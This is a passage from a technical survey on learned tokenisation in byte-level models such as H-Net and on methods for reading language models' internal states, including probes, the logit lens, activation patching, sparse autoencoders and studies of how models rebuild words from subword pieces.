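The researchers multiply this term by only 0.03, so it is a weak constraint. With a target of 6, their models averaged 4.7 to 4.8 bytes per chunk. In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026) object that developers still have to tune the target by hand. They propose raising it during training, from 5 to 6.5 in their experiments, although these values are also set by hand.

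The target also affects what kind of unit the model can learn. Cutting English at spaces and punctuation gives chunks of about 6 bytes, so a target of 6 corresponds to roughly one chunk per word. In Tamil, where most characters take three bytes, 6 bytes are only two characters.

### Where H-Net cuts

In the English passages that Hwang and colleagues show, the simple version of H-Net cuts mostly at spaces, although nothing in its training marks spaces as special. A version with two rounds of chunking first cuts at spaces and near the beginnings of words, then groups some words into phrases like "the backbone" and "such as". When the researchers deleted spaces from a passage, the model often still cut between the words, so it does not rely on the space character alone. These observations come from a few illustrative passages rather than from measurements.

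At about 1.3 billion parameters, the simple version predicted English about as well as a transformer with a BPE tokeniser. Its loss was 0.728 bits per byte, a measure that does not depend on the tokeniser, and the transformer's was 0.730. The gain was larger in Chinese, which has no spaces. The two-round version reached 0.703, compared with 0.740 for a transformer with Llama 3's tokeniser and 0.748 for a model that used a fixed rule to cut at nearly every Chinese character. The two-round version's chunks averaged 5.8 bytes, or about two characters.

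### Learned boundaries and morphemes

Segmental language models are an older way of learning boundaries and language together. Like Kudo's Unigram method, they add up the probabilities of all possible segmentations of a text, but a neural network calculates the probability of each piece from the text before it:

$$P(X) = \sum_{\mathbf{x}\in\mathcal{S}(X)}\ \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

This makes them about ten times slower to train than ordinary transformers.

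*What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (Vemula and Krishnamurthy, 2026) compared small segmental models and H-Nets in 18 languages. It scored the models' boundaries on MorphScore data by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. H-Net scored below 0.1 in every language, while the segmental models ranged from about 0.26 in Telugu to 0.65 in Hindi. *H-NET++* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2025) had reported far higher scores for Persian, both for the original H-Net and for its extended version.

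| Study | Model | Parameters | Languages | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vemula and Krishnamurthy | Segmental | 2 million | 18 | 0.26 to 0.65 |
| Vemula and Krishnamurthy | H-Net | 3 million | 18 | below 0.1 |
| Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama | H-Net | 248 million | Persian | 0.684 |
| Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama | H-Net++ | 252 million | Persian | 0.738 |

Persian is also one of the 18 languages in the first study, so the same architecture scored below 0.1 for Persian in one study and 0.684 in the other.

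Much of the score gap between segmental models and H-Nets probably comes from the rules imposed on the models. Vemula and Krishnamurthy limited the segmental models' pieces to five characters, which forces a cut inside every longer word, and gave these models a list of the 10,000 most frequent words. Their H-Nets had no such limit and cut mostly at spaces. A word left whole misses every morpheme boundary inside it, so a model can score near zero even if its chunks are readable words.

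Some of their H-Net figures don't fit this account, though. They report five or more chunks per word in languages such as Tamil, but also chunks of 17 to 18.5 characters in languages with non-Latin scripts. For both to be true of Tamil, its words would have to be more than 80 characters long.

Even with these rules, training does not steadily move the segmental models towards morphemes. The English model first divided "reaping" as rea|ping and later as reap|ing. The Tamil model divided வகுத்து correctly early in training, as வகு|த்து, but later switched to a division that separates a vowel sign from its consonant. The segmental models matched morphemes better than BPE did, but in many languages Unigram did better still.

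Model size and training data may explain part of the difference between the two Persian results. The larger H-Net was trained on 1.4 billion tokens and the small one on about 7 million words. The tests also differ. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama marked morpheme boundaries in 2,000 whole sentences, and if their count includes boundaries between words, a model that cuts at spaces gets credit for them. Persian spelling also marks many boundaries inside words with an invisible character called the zero-width non-joiner, commonly between a noun and its plural ending.

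The router in H-Net++ reads the bytes in both directions, so it can use what follows a possible boundary, and it treats the non-joiner specially. The training loss also includes a term that rewards agreement with a rule-based analyser of Persian morphemes, although the paper describes the result as learned without explicit morphological supervision. The paper reports that predictions get slightly worse without this term, but it does not report how the F1 score changes.

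A more basic problem is that the Persian scores are inconsistent with the reported chunk sizes. MegaByte, a comparison model, supposedly cuts once every 256 bytes, yet it has a precision of 35.4% and a recall of 27.8%. That implies about four cuts for every five true boundaries, so the boundaries would have to be about 200 bytes apart. But H-Net++ makes nearly as many cuts as there are true boundaries, and its word chunks average 5 to 11 bytes, so the boundaries would have to be roughly that close together. These figures cannot all be right, and the 73.8% is weak evidence that H-Net++ discovered Persian morphology.

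### Boundaries and difficulty

Morphemes may be the wrong standard for a mechanism whose purpose is to save computation. Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *SOMBRERO*, instead measure whether the large network runs where prediction is hard. If $s_{t+1}$ is the surprisal of the next byte (the negative logarithm of its probability) and $b_t$ is 1 where a chunk starts and 0 elsewhere, their boundary enrichment is

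$$B = \frac{\sum_t b_t\,s_{t+1}\,/\,\sum_t b_t}{\sum_t s_{t+1}\,/\,T}$$

This ratio is the average surprisal just after a chunk starts, divided by the average over all $T$ positions. Cutting at every fifth byte gives 1.00. An H-Net with about a billion parameters, trained on English, German, code and mathematics, reached only 1.19.

The large main network runs after the model has read the first byte of a chunk, so it helps to predict the second byte. It can help to predict the first letter of a word only if the chunk starts at the space before that letter. The H-Net that Neitemeier and colleagues trained tended to start chunks at the first letter, so it used the main network to predict the second letter, which is usually easier.

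The same shift complicates tests of morphology. A chunk that starts at the "k" of "books" is well placed for predicting the plural "s", but a test that requires exact boundary positions would count boo|ks as an error unless it allowed for the shift.

SOMBRERO, a modified version of H-Net, blends vectors byte by byte instead of chunk by chunk, and has an extra loss term that raises the boundary score where the next byte is hard to predict. Its enrichment was 3.04, and its loss was 0.657 bits per byte, compared with 0.670 for H-Net. At 2.2 billion parameters, the two models had practically the same loss (0.613) but still divided text quite differently, with an enrichment of 3.1 for SOMBRERO and 2.0 for H-Net.

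### The effect of the byte encoding

A router can use only the bytes it has already read, and in many scripts the first byte of a character gives very little information. In Hindi, the letter क (ka) followed by the vowel sign ि forms one written character, कि (ki), while क followed by the letter म (ma) forms two. A model that divides text into written characters must cut after क only in the second case. But the vowel sign and म each take three bytes in UTF-8, and only the third byte differs. A router that reads one byte past the possible boundary, as H-Net's does, has to treat the two cases alike, however it is trained.

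Kim (2026), in *The Right Byte First*, tested an encoding that writes such characters as two bytes, with the more informative one first. He trained small networks to find the boundaries between written characters in 17 languages with scripts related to Devanagari, the script of Hindi. With one byte of lookahead, the error (the average of the rates of missed boundaries and false cuts) was 8.76% for UTF-8 and 0.06% for the new encoding. Reversing the two bytes raised the new encoding's error to 8.62%, so byte order matters here, not just the number of bytes. When the networks could see the whole next character, UTF-8's error fell to 0.20%.

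Kim's experiment shows that UTF-8, itself a human choice, prevents a router with a short context from detecting some boundaries. It does not show where an H-Net would divide the text without being given the correct boundaries, because Kim trained his networks on them.

### Whether the units are easier to read

In English, H-Net's chunks are often easier to recognise than subwords, since many are whole words or short phrases. They are harder to study as a set because H-Net can divide the same word differently in different contexts and has no vocabulary that people can inspect entry by entry, as they can with BPE. It also has no merges or fixed tokens, so the methods for inferring training data from merges and for finding under-trained tokens cannot be applied. The vector that enters the main network for a chunk is also hard to label. It comes from the chunk's first byte, before the encoder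 has read the rest, so it mostly carries information about the preceding text.

A model can keep dividing text where its old tokeniser did, even after the tokeniser is removed. Some developers convert an existing subword model to read bytes and train a boundary predictor to imitate the old tokeniser. Kim examined Bwen-8B, a conversion of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, in 18 languages whose text the original tokeniser splits into many pieces. The converted model kept at least 97% of the original cuts in each language, including many inside written characters.

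Haltiuk (2026), in *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries*, suggests that developers could retrain the boundaries of such models without changing the knowledge stored in them, but has not yet tested this. If it works, people could choose boundaries for readability. Training alone has not produced readable boundaries so far. Among these models, those with short pieces and a word list match morphemes most closely, but Unigram, which learns its vocabulary separately, often matches them better.

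## Methods for reading a model's internal states

A model turns each piece of text into hidden states, however it divides the text. These states have no labels, so researchers have to interpret them by relating them to something else, such as a list of grammatical tags, the model's own vocabulary or a second sentence. That choice affects what researchers can find.

### Linear probes

A probe needs hidden states and a label for each one, such as "noun" or "verb". A linear probe multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, adds a vector and turns the result into a probability for each label:

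$$P(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Training adjusts only $A$ and $b$ and leaves the language model unchanged. Researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on text that was not in its training data. People supply the labels, so a probe can only find categories that someone has already thought of. They also choose the form of the probe, which can change the conclusion.

A powerful enough probe can learn the labels itself, even if the model has not organised its hidden states around them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They gave every word a random part-of-speech tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a probe to predict these tags. The language model cannot have learned random tags in pretraining, so the probe can only succeed by memorising which word has which tag. They call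 the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}$$

A linear probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018, predicted the real tags of English text with 97.2% accuracy and the random tags with 71.2%, a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so the extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the random tags to 80.6%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real ones.

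Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have the higher accuracy just because individual words are easier to identify from it.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between finding structure and learning the task. For them, probing means estimating the mutual information between a label $T$ and a hidden state $R$:

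$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before the hidden state is known, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's average loss cannot be lower than $H(T \mid R)$, so subtracting that loss from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the information the hidden state contains about the label. The probe with the lowest average loss gives the tightest bound, and deliberately weakening a probe only makes the estimate worse.

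They acknowledge that their argument has an awkward consequence. A model computes its hidden states from the sentence, so these cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence does, and finding that information in them is not a discovery. However, the information can become easier or harder to extract from layer to layer, which is a good reason to keep using simple probes. Attention and MLP blocks both begin by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix, so they can extract linearly decodable information in a single step.

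Pimentel and colleagues also compared the hidden states of BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words, with representations of the same words without context in eleven languages. BERT's hidden states gave a higher estimate of information about part of speech in only five of the languages. A part-of-speech probe may therefore succeed mainly because the hidden state identifies the word.

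A model may encode information that a linear probe fails to find. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

### Removing what a probe finds

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) extended probing to test whether a model uses a property. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used from the hidden states, and trained a new probe on the result. They repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT could still predict a masked word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

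| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 57.7% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 84.4% | 57.0% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Grammatical relation to another word | 71.2% | 57.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Elazar and colleagues removed linguistic information from BERT just before the word-prediction step. Probes read phrase starts and parts of speech about equally well, but only removing parts of speech did much harm to BERT's predictions. The result for grammatical relations is uninformative because the random control did just as much damage. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which this experiment did not test.

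The outcome also depends on how cleanly the procedure removes the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original removal method with two newer ones. In two of three cases with the original method, deleting random directions did more harm than deleting the property. This did not happen with the newer methods.

### The logit lens

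The logit lens needs no labels and no training. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer and applies the step that normally follows the last layer. A model with $L$ layers computes its output scores as

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Bigl(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\Bigr)$$

where $F_k$ is everything that layer $k$ adds to the residual stream, $\mathrm{Norm}$ is a rescaling step and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The logit lens sets the sum to zero:

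$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The hidden state at "Tower" after layer 20 gives "France" as the top token and "Paris" as the third.

The output can only be a ranking of the model's own tokens. Llama 3.1 70B needs four tokens for "Colosseum", so no entry in the ranking stands for the Colosseum as a whole. The problem is worse for languages whose text is split into more tokens, where the top entry may be only part of a word or even part of a character.

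Researchers who look for particular words in a model's internal states have to choose them with tokenisation in mind. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) compared the probability of a Chinese word in the middle layers with that of its English translation. They used 139 Chinese words that were single tokens in Llama 2's 32,000-token vocabulary and had single-token English translations. For German, French and Russian, they dropped words that began with the same token as the English word, because that token would not distinguish the two languages. This left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. Their results therefore concern short, common words, mostly nouns.

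The method also assumes that middle layers represent tokens in the same way as the last layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the method works reasonably well for GPT-2 but poorly for several other models. For BLOOM, a multilingual model, the top token in more than half of the layers was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others. In most layers, the lens's average distribution differed from the model's output by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. By the same measure, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits.

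Their alternative, the tuned lens, first passes the hidden state through a learned correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ can correct for what later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ can correct for differences in how layers represent the same thing. Training adjusts both to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final prediction. This greatly reduces the bias, but it can also hide what a researcher is looking for. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it would learn to turn an English-like intermediate state into the non-English answer that follows.

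Even a clear reading shows only that information can be decoded. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, uses only readings from the last ten layers and does not treat them as direct causal evidence. Readings from early layers can also reflect word frequency more than content. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the ten most frequent tokens dominate the top predictions in early layers, and that rarer tokens that fit the context replace them in later layers.

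### Activation patching

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. In the example from Lincroft and colleagues, the source prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, and the target prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model completes with "Rome". The researchers save the hidden states from the source run, then run the model on the target prompt with one hidden state replaced by the saved one from the same layer. Copying the layer-20 state at "Tower" changes the answer to "Paris", although the logit lens ranked "France" above "Paris" in that state.

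To measure the effect, researchers often report the fraction of the gap that a patch closes. Let $m$ be any score that is high in the source run and low in the target run. Then

$$\text{fraction closed} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{target}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{target}}}$$

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend using the difference between the two answers' logits, which are their scores before softmax. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

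| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Target | 8 | 11 | −3 |
| Target with patch | 12 | 9 | 3 |

The patch raises the difference from −3 to 3. The full gap is from −3 to 5, so the patch closes 6/8 of it, or 75%. The percentage would be 0% for a patch with no effect and negative for one that made "Rome" more likely.

The measured effect of a patch depends on the choice of score. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, the probability of "Paris" would be 99% in the source run, 5% in the target run and 95% with the patch. The same patch would then close 96% of the gap in probability.

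The score can also come from hidden states instead of the output. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), which studies how models rebuild words, uses the similarity between a late-layer hidden state from the patched run and the source's representation of the word in that layer. If the similarity is 0.2 without the patch, 0.5 with it and 0.8 in the source run, the patch closes half of the gap between the unpatched run and the source run.

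Activation patching can only find components that handle the difference between two prompts, so the researcher's main decision is which two to compare. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" locates information about the landmark. Using the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead locates information about the prompt's language, and could miss the components that recall the city if both languages share them.

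Some researchers create the second run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words instead of replacing the words. Zhang and Nanda compared both approaches on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect of patching MLP blocks peaked clearly around layer 16. When words were replaced, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur with ordinary text, and they recommend replacing words.

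Copying a state from the run that produces the behaviour into another run tests whether the state is sufficient for that behaviour, while copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the other prompt consists of random words, copying only the head's output into that run does not produce "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing, but copying the neuron's output does. In the opposite direction, overwriting either the head's or the neuron's output with values from the random-word run destroys the answer.

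Redundancy can hide a component's importance. In some models, backup attention heads take over when researchers disable the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so the test showed only the remaining 30%.

A patch can also change a model's output through a route that the model does not normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which the patched direction had two parts. One part varied with the concept but had no influence on the output, while the other could influence the output but was normally inactive. The patch carried the concept into the second part and so changed the answer. Patching therefore shows that changing a state affects behaviour, but establishing that the unmodified model produces its answer in the same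 way requires further tests.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and patching both require a hypothesis in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for recurring directions in hidden states without one. Researchers collect a large number of hidden states from one layer and train a small network to rewrite each as a sum of a few features. The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder adds the features up again:

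$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b + Dz = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a column of the matrix $D$. A common training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$$

averaged over all the hidden states. The left term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the right term penalises activity, so most features are inactive at any given position.

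A hidden state with two numbers is enough to show the effect. Let $h = (1.2, 1.6)$, let $b$ be zero, and suppose the dictionary contains the directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both $1.2\,d_1 + 1.6\,d_2$ and $2\,d_3$ reproduce $h$ exactly. The total activity is 2.8 for the first and 2 for the second, so the loss is lower for the second, which uses a single feature. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when $z_3$ is 1.95 rather than 2, because lowering $z_3$ slightly reduces the activity penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error. Some newer designs avoid this shrinkage with a different rule, such as keeping a fixed number of the most active features.

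For each token position, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a short list of active features and their strengths. People choose the layer, the training text, the number of features and the degree of sparsity, and these choices can determine whether the SAE finds the right features. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known features. One SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 features per input, but only 23.4% when it kept 50. In real language models, the true features are not known in advance, so recovery cannot be checked this way. An SAE can also split one concept across several features, or represent some cases of a broad feature with a narrower one instead, so an inactive feature does not prove that the information is absent. Another training run may produce a different set of features.

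To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers can change its activity from $z$ to $z'$ and let the model continue. The edit should leave the reconstruction error alone:

$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

If researchers instead replaced $h$ with the decoded vector, they would also delete everything the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so they could not tell which change caused the effect.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) made such edits to compare the information a probe can read with the information a model uses. They instructed Google's Gemma 2 9B to respond to factual statements with the wrong answer, "True" or "False", and used a probe to predict from its hidden states whether each statement was true. They then ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely each matched the probe's direction, and again by how strongly the model's answer responded to it. Only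 two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

Removing 16 features that ranked high on longer versions of both lists changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random features changed 1%. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller on statements the researchers had not used for the ranking, where removing 28 shared features changed 12.2% of the answers and removing 28 probe-only features changed 8.5%.

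### The present standing of sparse autoencoders

Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies of SAEs published up to October 2026. They advise starting with a well-tuned probe on the original hidden states when researchers can already name the property they are looking for. They advise comparing SAE features with a simple direction, such as the difference between the average hidden states for two kinds of text, when the goal is to change a model's behaviour. On one benchmark for controlling the output language, the simple direction scored 84.5 and its SAE counterpart scored 42.3. The two methods were applied at different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole difference.

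They consider SAEs most useful for discovery, when researchers do not know what to look for or want to ask many questions with the same set of features. Much of the work on multilingual models is of this kind, and probes there can only test for categories taken from existing grammars. However, success in prediction or control does not establish what the model itself computes, and Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for separate evidence of that.

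### Automatic labels

A dictionary with thousands of features is too large to label by hand, so researchers give the task to a second language model. This model receives passages in which a feature is highly active and writes a short description of what they have in common. To test the description, a model uses it to predict where the feature will be active in new passages, and researchers compare these predictions with the actual activity. Other methods describe what a feature does to the output instead of what activates it.

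Suppose a feature is active on "houses", "churches" and "towers", so the labels "plural nouns" and "buildings" both fit. New passages about hotels and bridges would not distinguish the two labels, but "house" and "dogs" would. If the feature is active on "dogs" but not on "house", "buildings" is wrong. The choice of test passages therefore matters as much as the labelling model. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples, and as better supported if it predicts activity on unseen text. The strongest support comes from near misses such as "house" and "dogs", which also show whether the label fits other features equally well.

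Good average scores do not guarantee that the features reflect anything the model learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite experiments in which features from models with random parameters scored about as well as those from trained models in several settings. Labels can also be ambiguous. A feature labelled "French text" could track the language, accented letters, or a few common French words.

### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

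An SAE describes a hidden state at one point in the model. A transcoder instead approximates what an MLP block does, by learning to predict the block's output from its input with sparse features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, write this as

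$$z_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}h'_\ell + b^\ell_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat m_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W^{\ell\to\ell'}_{\text{dec}} z_\ell + b^{\ell'}_{\text{dec}}$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the input to the MLP block of layer $\ell$ and $\hat m_{\ell'}$ is the predicted output of the block in layer $\ell'$. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty uses a function that levels off, so a very active feature costs little more than a moderately active one. A further term discourages features that are never active.

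An attribution graph uses these features to trace a single prediction. Its nodes are the features active at each token position, together with the input tokens and the output. For each pair of features, the strength of the connection is

$$a = \sum_s f_s^\top J_s\, g$$

Here $f_s$ is the vector the earlier feature adds to the MLP output of layer $s$, $g$ is the direction the later feature reads, and $J_s$ describes how a change at layer $s$ reaches the later feature's input. To calculate $J_s$, researchers hold the attention weights and other non-linear steps fixed at their values from the actual run, so every remaining effect is linear. If $a$ is 0.5, one more unit of the earlier feature raises the later feature's input by half a unit.

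The full graph is too large to read, so researchers keep only part of it. Harrasse and colleagues kept the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the output and the connections that account for 95%. They also trained their transcoders on equal amounts of text from five languages, because training mostly on English would produce more features for English and make the comparison between languages unfair.

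Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model attended to those positions. The graph also describes the transcoder's approximation, which may differ from the model's own computation. Connections in the graph are therefore predictions about how changing a feature would affect the real model, and researchers still have to test them by making the change.

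### Measuring how far languages share features

To find out whether a feature belongs to one language or several, Harrasse and colleagues count the text sequences in which it is active. If $A_l(f)$ is the count for language $l$ and there are $L$ languages, the feature's language entropy is

$$p_l(f) = \frac{A_l(f)}{\sum_{l'}A_{l'}(f)}, \qquad H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}p_l(f)\log p_l(f)$$

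Dividing by $\log L$ makes the result range from 0, for a feature active in only one language, to 1, for a feature equally active in all of them. Here are the values for three invented features, each active in 100 sequences.

| English | French | German | Arabic | Chinese | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |

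The sample must contain the same amount of text in each language. If 90% of it were English and the rest were split evenly among the other four, a feature that responds equally to all five languages would have an entropy of 0.29 and look fairly language-specific. Entropy also doesn't measure what a feature responds to, so a feature that is active on commas has high entropy even though it represents no shared meaning. A feature for a French place name can have low entropy without representing the French language.

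Jaccard overlap compares two sets of active features, for example those for a sentence and its translation. It is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If an English sentence activates eight features and its French translation activates six, with four in common, then ten different features are active in total and the overlap is 4/10, or 0.4. The overlap could be at most 6/8, or 0.75, because the sets differ in size.

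Some studies calculate overlap differently. Tiwari and colleagues divide the number of shared features by the length of one list, so two lists of 16 features that share two have an overlap of 12.5%. The Jaccard overlap of the same lists is 2/30, or 6.7%. Either figure should be compared with a baseline, because some features are active on almost any text. An overlap of 40% between translations means little if unrelated sentences overlap by 35%.

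The table lists whether each method can show that information is decodable, that the model uses it, or both.

| Method | Main human choice | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labels and form of the probe | Decodable |
| Amnesic probing | Labels and removal method | Both |
| Logit lens, tuned lens | Tokens to look for | Decodable |
| Activation patching | Pair of prompts and score | Used |
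| Sparse autoencoder | Layer, training text, dictionary size and sparsity | Decodable; both if researchers also edit the features |
| Automatic label | Passages for writing and testing the label | Decodable; used only if the label also predicts the effects of edits |
| Cross-layer transcoder with attribution graph | Training text and how much of the graph to keep | Decodable; both if edits to the real model confirm the graph |
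| Language entropy, Jaccard overlap | Sample of text and baseline | Decodable |

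## How a model rebuilds words from pieces

Llama 2's tokeniser splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. The model can still use the word correctly, so its layers must combine the pieces into a representation of the whole word. Researchers call this detokenisation. In models that generate text, information only moves from earlier positions to later ones, so the position of the last piece is the first that can receive information from all the pieces.

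### Whole words at the last piece

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for whole words in the hidden states of Llama 2 7B. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens between words, while keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. They then used a simple classifier, which labels each hidden state by its nearest neighbours, to separate words from nonwords. At the last token, it did little better than chance in the first few layers but reached 89% accuracy in layer 13. At the second-to-last token, it reached only 61%, so it wasn't just detecting tokens that often occur together.

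To find out which word a hidden state represents, the researchers took words that have their own token and split them into pieces, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". Using a variant of the logit lens, they compared the hidden state at the last piece with every input embedding. In layer 15, the closest embedding was the original word's in more than 80% of cases. When they introduced a typo instead, the closest embedding was still the correctly spelled word's in about 40% of cases.

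Words without a token of their own have no embedding to compare with. To test these, Kaplan and colleagues used a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word twice, and replaced the word with the hidden state from its last piece. The model wrote out the complete word 64% of the time with states from layers 5 to 7, and it reproduced 77.4% of the words from at least one layer. The researchers conclude that the model has an inner lexicon larger than the tokeniser's vocabulary, and suggest that the other 22.6% may be missing from it. However, a word could be in the lexicon even if its hidden state does not work in this prompt.

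Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found a different sign of the same process. They trained linear probes to identify a token and its neighbours from the hidden state at that token's position. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last piece of a name or multi-token word, but not at other tokens. In "Star Wars", for example, the probes could no longer identify either "Star" or "Wars" from the state at "Wars" after a few layers.

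They turned this erasure into a score for any sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$:

$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{1}{1+2n}\Bigl(\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\ \sum_{i=-2}^{-1} w(t,i)\,\delta(t,i)\Bigr)$$

A probe at position $t$ assigns a probability to the correct token at position $t+i$, and $\delta(t,i)$ is how much that probability falls between layers 1 and 9. The weight $w$ is 1 if that token is in the sequence and −1 otherwise. A high score means the model erases information about the tokens in the sequence but not about their neighbours.

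However, the score is a poor way to list a model's words. From 500 Wikipedia articles, it recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but the sequences included fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama 3 8B, only 5% of the recovered sequences were words or names.

"Erasure" is also too strong a term. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, the same model could write out all the pieces of a word from a state in layers 5 to 7, where the probes already do badly. The state probably identifies the word as a whole, and later layers can convert it back into pieces.

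### Attention first, then the MLP

Neither study isolates what each part of a layer contributes. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter address this with 8,933 English words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B. They split each word artificially, so that the unsplit word provides a reference. Their measure of success, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between two hidden states near the end of the model:

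$$\text{canonicity} = \frac{h_{\text{split}}\cdot h_{\text{single}}}{\lVert h_{\text{split}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{single}}\rVert}$$

The state $h_{\text{split}}$ comes from the last piece of the split word and $h_{\text{single}}$ from the single token, both after the second-to-last layer. A value of 1 means the two states point in the same direction.

Canonicity also predicts whether the model will continue a split word as it would the unsplit one. The most likely next token was the same in 78% of cases for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth. After ad|vanced, the model predicts tokens such as "technology", as it does after the single token. After advance|d, it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the final "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". Similarly, sh|own has a canonicity of 0.96 and show|n only 0.29. The split a linguist would choose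 fails in both words, so splitting at a morpheme boundary does not necessarily make a word easier to rebuild.

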